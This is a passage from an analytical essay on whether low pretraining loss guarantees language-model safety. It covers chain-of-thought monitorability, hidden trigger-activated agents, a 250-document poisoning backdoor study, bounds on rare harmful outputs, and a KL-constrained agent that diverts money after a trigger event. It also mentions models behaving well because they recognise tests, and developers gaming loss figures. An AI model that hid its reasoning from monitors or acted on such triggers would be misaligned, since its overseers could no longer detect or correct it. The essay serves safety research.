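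The second is that developers could easily make their losses look worse. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give a crude example. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing one, so the first Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports them, are subtler. A company could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training, or train partly on a different objective, without making the finished product worse. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a worse one costs the company almost nothing, whereas worse results on tests of ability lose it sales.

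A model with a very low loss on text it has not seen must predict that text well, but this kind of gaming means that a model with a high loss isn't necessarily weak. Larsen and colleagues would rely on technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train a model briefly to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden. They admit that it may be unclear whether changing the training objective or tokenizer counts as gaming when a company has other reasons to do it.

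### Ability gained after pretraining

Kaplan's first objection has the most evidence. The table compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The two companies' losses are in different units.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
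| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz draws the same lesson from OpenAI's graph. The loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress came from post-training.

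Ivanov estimated how much ability models gain in this way. He fitted the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their release dates and their base models' tokenizer-adjusted loss. With loss held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so about 52% of the pace would remain under a cap on loss (95% confidence interval, 35% to 75%). If this carried over to the leading companies, a cap would roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would carry over, particularly if post-training and longer reasoning became the only ways to improve.

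Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. That AI could then probably build even more capable ones despite the cap. They also worry about what they call overhang, in which companies keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If somebody stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, ability could jump quickly. They still favour the proposal because it would provide more time and could be the start of a broader standard, but they would like it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

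The table raises another problem for the claim that near-perfect prediction makes a model safe. A loss of 0.904 guarantees no more about o1 than it does about GPT-4o's base model. Reinforcement learning made o1 far more capable, and both porby and Hubinger et al. expect this stage of training to be the most likely to give a model goals.

Kaplan's third drawback is that a cap would push companies towards exactly that stage. They would take smaller base models and train them much harder with rewards. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a careless reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence that stronger base models are the safer choice, he gives results from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the same generation of post-training. The scores measure misaligned behaviour, so lower is better:

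- Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Fable 5.2: 2.67

The audit found less misbehaviour in assistants built on better base models. Kaplan suggests that a stronger base model generalises better from alignment training, though he calls the evidence preliminary. With four models from one company, we can't separate the effect of prediction from that of size. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, so some of its good behaviour may have been for the test. Even if the trend is real, it suggests that a good predictor is easier to train into a well-behaved assistant, which is a different claim from porby's. The assistant's safety would still depend on that later training.

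Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including the finished model's general ability, its skill at evading monitors, and the share of the company's research that AIs do. Both companies have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's, to test models before release.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Pachocki ties his first limit to a successor for chain-of-thought monitoring because falling loss may weaken the current method. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs of deception or harmful plans. This works less well if the model can do the hard part of the reasoning without writing it down.

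In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study that Pachocki helped to lead, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) used two indirect measures of how hard it is to monitor a model through its written reasoning. These were how well the model reasons without written steps and how well it can control what its written steps show. They found that lower base-model loss and some changes to the network's design improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text by other models can increase control over what the written steps show. They describe both measures as imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor this way as developers scale them up. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's loss and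 what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning.

In pretraining, a model can't make notes before it predicts the next word of an essay. Yudkowsky pointed out that people spend hours or days on some of the text in the data, while the network has a fixed number of layers in which to predict each token. Any thinking that improves the prediction has to happen in the network's internal computations, and training for lower loss rewards more of it.

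Unwritten reasoning makes a model harder to inspect even if the model has no motive to hide anything. Porby hoped that a predictor without aims would be easier to inspect because it would lack that motive. If a model did contain an inner agent, better unwritten reasoning would let it plan more without leaving anything for a monitor to read. Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising tests and training as their loss falls, an ability that a deceptive agent needs.

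Kaplan accepts that unwritten reasoning grows as loss falls, and reports that one of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5.1, was better than earlier ones at controlling its written reasoning on request. But he argues that monitoring models can improve along with the models they monitor, and that limiting pretraining without limiting reinforcement learning would be riskier. It is uncertain whether monitors would keep up, because even a better monitor cannot read reasoning that is never written down. It would have to rely on the model's actions or on its internal activity, which researchers can so far interpret only in part.

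## How much behaviour a small loss rules out

Suppose someone found the entropy floor and a model's excess loss was 0.001 per token. OpenAI publishes losses to three decimal places, so a gap that small would barely show, and most people would call the model near perfect. An inner agent could still change the output to some extent, which we can calculate with a little algebra.

### From one token to a whole text

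Losses computed with natural logarithms come in units called nats. Excess loss adds up over a text, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn products into sums. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that for texts of a fixed length

number of tokens × excess loss per token = KL divergence over whole texts

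At 0.001 nats a token, a text of 1,000 tokens has a total excess of 1 nat.

This divergence compares real texts with texts that the model writes alone, from the first token to the last, even though pretraining scores the model only on contexts from the data. A model that strays into text nobody would write must first choose a wrong token in a context that could have come from the data. The loss covers that choice, so a small loss limits how often the model strays, but it doesn't cover what the model writes afterwards.

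Now take an event that never happens in the data, such as council minutes that break off into an order for paperclips. Let m be the probability that the model writes such a text. All its probabilities add up to one, so it has at most 1 − m left for the texts that do occur. The cheapest way to make room is to shrink the probability of every real text by the same factor, 1 − m. This adds −log(1 − m) to the loss on each text, and any other arrangement costs more on average. The total excess is therefore at least −log(1 − m), which rearranges to

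m ≤ 1 − exp(−total excess)

For a model with an excess of 0.001 nats per token, the limit depends on the length of the text:

| Tokens | Total excess (nats) | Highest possible probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A real model may stay far below these limits, but an agent could reach them. If it took control of 63% of all 1,000-token texts from the start and left the rest to a perfect predictor, the total excess loss would be 1 nat, so the loss alone can't give a tighter limit. To keep the event's probability below one in a million over 1,000 tokens, the excess loss would have to be under a billionth of a nat per token.

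A similar calculation works for events that occur rarely in the data. If one real text in a million contains a fraud and the total excess loss is 0.001 nats, the model could produce fraud in about one text in a thousand. The bound keeps the probability low in absolute terms but allows it to be a thousand times the rate in real text.

The loss also penalises a model much more for leaving out continuations that occur than for adding ones that don't. After "The motion was", a model that gave no probability to "defeated" would have an infinite loss the first time a motion failed. Giving 1% to a word that never appears there would add only about 0.01 nats to the loss each time the phrase came up. An inner agent with its own plans mostly needs to add continuations, which is the kind of error the loss penalises less.

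### Rare prompts

Those limits apply to texts in general, but a user cares about what the model does after one particular prompt. Say that a share p of all texts begins with that prompt. The total excess is an average over texts, so the prompt contributes p times the divergence of the model's continuations from the real ones. No prompt's contribution can be negative. Therefore

divergence after the prompt ≤ total excess / p

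If the prompt begins one text in a billion, an average excess loss of 0.001 nats per text still allows the model's continuations to diverge from the real distribution by a million nats. A divergence of 100 nats is enough for complete misbehaviour, because the model then typically gives the real continuation less than 10⁻⁴³ of the probability it should have, and in practice never writes that continuation. A divergence that large adds only 100 × 0.000000001 = 0.0000001 nats to the average loss per text, or 0.0000000001 nats per token if texts are 1,000 tokens long.

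| Share of texts that begin with the prompt | Added to the average text by 100 nats of misbehaviour | Total excess that would keep never-seen behaviour after the prompt below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.00000000001 |

Nobody would find this by measuring the loss. A test set of a million texts has about one chance in a thousand of containing the one-in-a-billion prompt. But people now send language models billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). If those queries were distributed like the training texts, somebody would use the prompt every day.

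Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe the same problem for machine learning in general. Training on average loss produces models that do well on average but may still do something terrible on very rare inputs. A change in the mix of inputs can make these much more common, especially when an adversary chooses them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also attributes the problem to the averaging in the training objective, and adds that large-scale use can make an unlikely event certain to happen eventually.

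A small loss is therefore weak evidence against Azazel, the demon who predicts well until he sees the signal he is waiting for. The rarer that signal is in the data, the less his plan raises the loss, and if the signal never appears, his plan doesn't raise the loss at all.

The calculation shows that a low loss is compatible with a model that behaves well everywhere except after one prompt, but it gives no reason to expect such a model. The network would have to recognise that prompt and respond to it differently, whereas ordinary generalisation would carry the good behaviour over from similar prompts. porby's case against hidden agents depends on arguments like this about what training produces, and the bound can't replace them.

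### Zero excess loss

Excess loss, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the lowest possible, is a sum of contributions from each prompt, none of which can be negative. If the excess loss is exactly zero, every contribution is zero, so the model's continuations have the same probabilities as the real ones after every prompt that the data can contain, however rare. This holds even if the model contains an inner agent. Zero excess loss doesn't constrain what the model does after prompts that have no chance of appearing in the data.

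A model with zero excess loss continues a prompt with harmful text as often as the data does. Suppose 90% of letters that begin by telling the reader that their bank account has been suspended go on to request a password. Then 90% of the model's continuations of that opening will include the request too.

Making the model safer than its data would raise the loss:

| Model's share of fraudulent letters | Excess loss per letter (nats) |
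|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.368 |
| 10% | 1.758 |
| 1% | 3.821 |

The table treats the choice between fraud and honesty as a single token and assumes the model predicts everything else perfectly. If a developer reduced the excess loss to zero again, all the fraud would return.

### What a limited tester would notice

Cao and Vempala study how well a model trained to predict one token at a time writes the next k tokens. They judge this with a tester, a program that reads the text so far and the next k tokens, then answers yes or no. One tester might look for grammatical mistakes and another for errors in a calculation.

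A tester's advantage is the difference between two alarm rates. For the first, we cut each real document at every possible position and record how often the tester raises an alarm about the k tokens that actually came next. For the second, the model writes the k tokens from the same cuts. If no tester up to a certain size has an advantage above some small number ε, the model is indistinguishable from the data to testers of that size.

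If the excess loss is known, it limits the advantage of every tester, however large:

advantage ≤ √(k × excess loss per token / 2)

With an excess loss of 0.001 nats per token and a window of 100 tokens, this gives 22%. Reducing that to 1% would require an excess loss of 0.000002 nats per token.

In practice nobody knows the excess loss, but the paper's main theorem doesn't require it. Suppose that some tester has an advantage of α. Making the model less likely to write text that the tester flags would then improve it. Cao and Vempala prove that this change lowers the loss by at least α²/4k per token, and that the improved network is only a little larger than the old one, because the main addition is the tester itself. So if the best network of a slightly larger size predicts hardly any better, no tester of the given size has much of an advantage. We can conclude this without finding a tester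 or knowing what it would look for.

The developer picks a network size at random from a suitable range, trains that network and a slightly larger one to the lowest loss they can reach, and keeps the smaller one if the larger one's loss is lower by less than ε²/4k. This works with a probability of at least 90%, and otherwise the developer tries the next size up. The developer could run this test without knowing the entropy floor, because it only compares the two networks' losses. However, the losses would have to be measured extremely precisely. For 100 tokens and an advantage of 1%, the threshold is 0.00000025 nats per token.

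The theorem is about recurrent networks, an older type than the transformer. It assumes that training finds the best possible network of each size, which real training doesn't guarantee. The network's running time may also need to grow exponentially with the window. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some texts, such as numbers followed by their prime factors, which are much easier to check than to find.

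Still, this is a strong result for a loss that scores one token at a time. If the training texts are correct calculations and a small program can check them, a model that meets the theorem's conditions will almost always calculate correctly over k tokens. It doesn't need to query a demonstrator for help, unlike the imitator in the 2022 theorem by Cohen and colleagues.

As a safety guarantee, the theorem has the same weakness as the loss. The documents that start each test come from the training distribution, and the tester's advantage is an average over them. A tester that flags output only after a one-in-a-billion prompt has an advantage of at most one in a billion, even if the model misbehaves after that prompt every time. The theorem also doesn't apply to prompts that couldn't have come from the training data. And because the tester compares the model with the data, a model that writes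 fraudulent letters as often as people do will pass.

### A behaviour learned from 250 documents

Networks can learn to do something strange in one rare context and behave normally everywhere else. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase by planting documents in the pretraining data that contained the phrase followed by gibberish.

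The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more ordinary text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data, varied the amount of ordinary text for the two smallest sizes, and trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The models wrote normally without the phrase.

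For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If learning the trick reduced its loss by five nats on each planted token, which is a guess, its average training loss would have fallen by 0.000008 nats. That is less than a hundredth of one unit in the last decimal place of OpenAI's published figures. A model's behaviour after one phrase can therefore change completely while its loss changes too little to notice.

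The researchers planted this behaviour on purpose, so the study is no evidence that ordinary pretraining creates hidden triggers, let alone hidden agents. The models were predicting correctly, since gibberish did follow the phrase in their training data. Anthropic adds that gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, and that it is unclear whether the same number of documents would be enough for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Earlier research found that planting insecure code or getting around a model's safety training was harder.

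The result also gives porby some support. If training on a few hundred documents can change what a model predicts after a rare phrase, training on a few hundred accurate ones might correct a model that was predicting wrongly there, however much other text there is. Those documents barely affect the average loss, but gradient descent updates the network on one small batch at a time, and a single document matters much more in a batch than in the whole data set. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of updates that include planted text to learn the planted behaviour. Training may therefore control behaviour in rare contexts better than the bound guarantees if those contexts appear often enough, but it provides no such correction for contexts that appear only a handful of times or never.

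A smaller experiment in the same study is relevant to Cohen and Hutter's argument that training gradually repurposes parts of a model that don't improve its predictions. Souly and colleagues took a public model with 6.9 billion weights, planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German, and then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the planted documents into the data. They had only three mixtures to compare, so they drew no conclusion about why the rate varied. Cohen and Hutter would expect the trigger to fade, but it was a simple habit, and an agent that understood training might try to protect itself.

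### Measuring rare harm directly

Since the loss guarantees so little about rare behaviour, some researchers try to measure that behaviour directly. Their methods don't require knowing the entropy floor, and they also work on finished assistants. The researchers count a harmful answer as harmful even if it is a faithful prediction.

If a model gives n answers to a prompt and none is harmful, the upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval for the probability of harm is about 3.7/n. To show that this probability is below one in a million, someone would have to collect about 3.7 million answers to that one prompt and find that none is harmful.

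Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. They treat all the model's possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. Their program explores the branches that look most likely to turn harmful, judging partly by the model's internal activity. When it finds a harmful answer, it multiplies the probabilities along that branch and adds the result to a running total. This total can't exceed the true probability of harm, even if the program searches badly, because any branches it missed could only add to the total.

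For one prompt, this method proved that Microsoft's Phi-4 had at least about a 3 in 10¹⁴ chance of giving a harmful answer. For another, it proved that Llama 3.2 3B had at least a 4 in 10 million chance. Ordinary sampling, also limited to 1,000 tokens, found no harmful answers to either prompt.

A safety case needs an upper bound on the probability of harm, and the upper bounds were much weaker. They came from ordinary sampling and ranged from 4% to 28% across the experiments, since 1,000 tokens sometimes covered only about a dozen answers. For Phi-4, the true probability could be anywhere between 3 in 10¹⁴ and 28%. The method can therefore prove that a model isn't perfectly safe after a given prompt, but not that harm is rare.

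Testing a model with one answer per prompt can greatly understate how many requests it might answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For the most resistant model, Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

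To avoid taking so many samples, they alter a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, sample from the copy, and then correct for the difference. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of ordinary sampling. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could alter the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one prompt may not hold for a paraphrase.

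Forecasting can extend the results of a small test to many more prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query in a small test is to produce a given harmful output. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to make this prediction for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their broader tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

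Nazeri and colleagues object that such forecasts come with no guarantee of accuracy. Their own bounds are guaranteed, but only for a single prompt, while the forecasts cover a whole population of queries. To make these forecasts, Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones, and that the worst cases get worse smoothly as the number of queries grows. A planted trigger phrase would break the second assumption, because queries without the phrase would look normal and extending their curve would not reveal what the phrase does.

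In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared a related method's predictions with real use. They took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They attributed most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which better engineering might remove.

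Rare failures would be hard to find even with better engineering. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of it appearing at all is 9.5%. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failure is likely and correcting for this afterwards, but this works only if the developer has some idea which conversations those are.

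Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how likely a language model is to produce a rare output. They used tiny transformers of one, two and four layers, and established the true probabilities by running each model more than four billion times. The outputs they chose had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had to estimate these from about 65,000 runs. The most accurate methods searched for inputs that made the rare output likely, then corrected their estimates for having favoured those inputs. A less accurate approach recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and used the pattern to estimate how often the model would reach a state that produced the output.

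Wu and Hilton remain interested in the less accurate approach because the more accurate one fails when nobody can find a bad input, as would happen with an agent waiting for a signal that is hard to guess. If the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs gave some sign of the agent, the less accurate approach might detect it without the signal. But they tested this approach only on single output tokens in very small networks, with inputs made of independently chosen tokens.

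All of these probabilities depend on which prompts the researchers chose. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built an artificial distribution of prompts and estimated how often those prompts lead models to write at excessive length or repeat themselves. The estimates changed substantially when they built the distribution differently. They warn that the results allow comparisons between models but don't show how often users would see the behaviour.

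## Which prompts and situations the model is used in

Developers measure a model's loss on contexts from existing text. In use, the contexts consist of prompts that users type, documents and command results that software adds, and the model's own earlier output. A small excess loss limits deviation in use only to the extent that these contexts resemble the text used to measure the loss.

### A bound for contexts in use

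For each context, divide its share of use by its share of the data to get its usage ratio. A context that makes up one in 1,000 in the data and one in 10 in use has a ratio of 100. The excess loss is the average, over the data, of the model's divergence at each context. An average over use has the same divergences but different weights. No weight grows by more than the largest usage ratio, and no divergence is negative, so

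average divergence in use ≤ largest usage ratio × excess loss

Suppose a council buys a model whose excess loss is 0.001 nats per token. The council uses the model to write its minutes, but mostly to manage its accounts by operating other software. The shares below are invented, and within each row the contexts occur in the same proportions in use as in the data.

| Context | Share of data | Share of use | Usage ratio | Average divergence in use if all the model's errors are here |
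|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Accounts run through software | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 5,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Everything else | nearly all | 4 in 10 | 0.4 | 0.0004 |

A divergence of a few nats per token is enough for a model to write something completely different from the data, so a limit of 5,000 rules out nothing. The true figure could also be as low as 0.0004 with the same measured loss. To guarantee an average of at most 0.01 nats in use, the council would need a model with an excess loss of 0.000000002.

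Long contexts can have enormous ratios, because the ratios of their tokens multiply. If every token is 1.1 times as likely in use as in the data, given the tokens before it, a context of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of about 10⁴¹. If a context could never occur in the data, its ratio is infinite, so the rule gives no limit, and the data doesn't define a correct prediction for it.

A model may still behave well when the ratio is large, but its loss doesn't show whether it will. For example, a model that has read many bookkeeping textbooks may run the council's accounts perfectly.

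### Prompts, long outputs and agent loops

People choose prompts to get particular outputs, so prompts that are rare in the training data can be common in use. Some of these prompts get harmful answers because the model predicts well. The 2026 essay *the persona selection model*, by researchers at Anthropic, describes two such prompts. A user can start the assistant's reply with words like "Sure, I'm happy to help", which makes helping the most consistent continuation. A user can also fill the prompt with examples of an assistant agreeing to everything, which is strong evidence that this assistant will agree too.

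In a long output, the model supplies most of the context itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how this affects accuracy. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it had to answer without reasoning first.

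If each step succeeded independently with probability p, a model would have an even chance of completing log 0.5 / log p steps without a mistake, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. But the researchers found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell somewhat even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone reduced accuracy. It fell further as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less prone to this.

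A faithful predictor should do the same. Say that one treasurer in ten is careless and gets 20% of entries wrong, while the others get 1% wrong. Before reading a ledger, a predictor expects 2.9% of its entries to be wrong. If two of the first ten are wrong, the odds that the treasurer is careless become

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.2 / 0.01)² × (0.8 / 0.99)⁸ = 8.1

which is a probability of 89%, and the chance of an error in the next entry rises to 18%. If the model wrote those ten entries itself, it will continue as the careless treasurer. This adds no excess loss, since real ledgers with two early mistakes continue that way too.

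Sinha and colleagues found that models that reason before answering were largely unaffected by their earlier mistakes. GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites this finding and earlier work in which models that went wrong in a conversation did not recover.

In an agent loop, software carries out the model's commands and adds the results to the model's context. If the council's agent pays an invoice twice, it then has to deal with a warning from the bank's system and a confused email from the supplier. Few texts in the council's archive look like this. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes how small errors, such as a minor fabrication or a noisy tool result, enter later contexts and accumulate until the outcome is unsafe. The agent's actions also affect which situations it meets next, so it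 partly determines its own usage ratios.

Reasoning helps with some of this, but models learn to reason mainly in post-training.

### Post-training as choosing a character

One view is that post-training leaves the predictor intact. According to *the persona selection model*, a base model can simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example counts as evidence about who the Assistant is, making characters who would have given that reply more likely and the others less likely.

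This explains some odd results. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began answering other questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century, because somebody who uses those names probably lived then. For instance, it said that the United States has 38 states.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the mathematics for training with rewards. If developers reward a model and do nothing else, its best strategy is to put all its probability on the single text with the highest reward. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence of the trained model from the base model. The best the model can then do is

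probability of a text = base model's probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole run of actions.

Suppose the council asks for reports on its finances. The base model writes 70% of them as an honest treasurer, 29% as a careless one and 1% as a fraudulent one, whose reports look the best. A judge gives honest reports a reward of 1, careless ones 0 and fraudulent ones 1.5.

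| Penalty β | Honest | Careless | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 1 | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.2% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 32% | less than 0.001% | 68% |

A mild update mostly removes careless reports, but a strong update selects fraudulent ones. Even if the base model predicts perfectly, the update in the last row makes fraudulent reports 68 times as common. Any errors the base model makes in such reports also become 68 times as common, just as they would if users had asked for those reports more often.

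The penalty may matter less in practice than in the formula. Hubinger and colleagues note that using an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the base model.

### Post-training as leaving prediction behind

Measurements suggest that post-training does more than select a character, so the result is not quite a predictor with a permanent prompt. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with versions trained on human preferences. The preference-trained versions were worse at predicting text, including chat data like that used to train them, and remained worse even after the researchers trained both versions further on the text they had to predict. On their own output, the preference-trained versions gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9,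 while the base models stayed well below 0.7.

Li and colleagues suggest that acting and predicting place conflicting demands on a model. An agent that writes a long answer or carries out a plan has to predict roughly what it will do next, so it helps to make its own actions predictable, while a predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty in other people's text.

Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions of a coin flip leaned towards the result that led to the task it preferred. They gave it a text in which a user promises to flip a coin, then ask it to solve a maths problem about dice if the coin lands heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It showed the same bias across many variants of the test, while its base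 model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

The coin is the user's, so the Assistant's character should not affect how it lands. porby's ideal predictor would not have this kind of bias, in which a preference about what happens changes a prediction. The preference in this case is a decent one. *The persona selection model* offers several explanations, including that the network has acquired the Assistant's preferences, or that the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes. But it also reports that, outside chats, post-trained models usually write much as base models do.

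Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the essay, leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals of their own and whether the theory will still hold after longer and more intensive post-training. The essay reports no obvious decline in the theory's usefulness during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

### Why staying close to a predictor does not restrain an agent

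A KL penalty keeps a trained agent close to its base model, but it can fail to preserve the base model's safety. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows why the agent might do something terrible even if the base model imitates people who never would.

Part of the problem is that two agents can each have a small divergence from the base model and still diverge greatly from each other. Suppose the treasurer would never divert money, but the base model has too little data to rule this out and gives it a probability of 1%. The treasurer's divergence from the base model is only −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. An agent that diverts money 1% of the time has zero divergence from the base model. Yet the agent's divergence from the treasurer is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the treasurer never does.

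Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that uses the Solomonoff prior, which favours shorter programs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that describes the treasurer. A slightly longer one says "act like that until event E happens, then do whatever earns the most reward".
2. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can tell them apart. If the addition takes Δ bits, the longer program keeps at least 2^−Δ of the shorter one's weight.
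3. Once E happens, an agent can follow the longer program. The imitator already gives that behaviour some probability, so the agent's total divergence from it is at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, however long the agent keeps going.

E could be the first time the council's balance passes a billion pounds. If the addition takes 100 bits, the agent diverges from the base model by at most 69 nats in total. Over a million tokens, that averages 0.00007 nats per token, which would look like near-perfect agreement.

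Making the imitator better at prediction hardly helps. As the data grows, it comes to include some simple events that had never happened before, but the simplest event that still hasn't happened becomes more complicated extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets. The treasurer's good character doesn't help either, because the imitator has never seen what the treasurer does after E.

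The theorem shows that an agent could earn nearly the maximum reward with little divergence, but not that training would find such an agent. The theorem also matters for safety only if earning that much reward is dangerous. The researchers think it often would be, since a capable agent might get the most reward by taking control of how people reward it.

The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight base model. An agent played a teacher talking with a student, played by Mixtral, and received a reward based on how positive a small classifier rated the student's replies. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

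With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then usually sent empty replies too, and the classifier scored these as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Starting this pattern used much of the budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted empty replies, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it learned this behavior only partially.

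With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real text than from the base model. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

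Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones with the same total budget, even though the budget per token was smaller. A model's behaviour can therefore change completely while the average divergence per token stays low, so the researchers advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

The researchers ran only seven agents and discarded one that had learned poorly. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm that reward-maximising plans in general are simple enough for the theorem to matter in practice. It does show an agent finding a simple pattern, unlike human behaviour, to which the base model gave a small probability, and then using it while diverging very little from the base model.

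Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the agent close to the cautious imitator from the 2022 theorem. This imitator assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns it. If the true model is still among the plausible ones, the agent must be at least as close to the demonstrator as it is to the imitator. But nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

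### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

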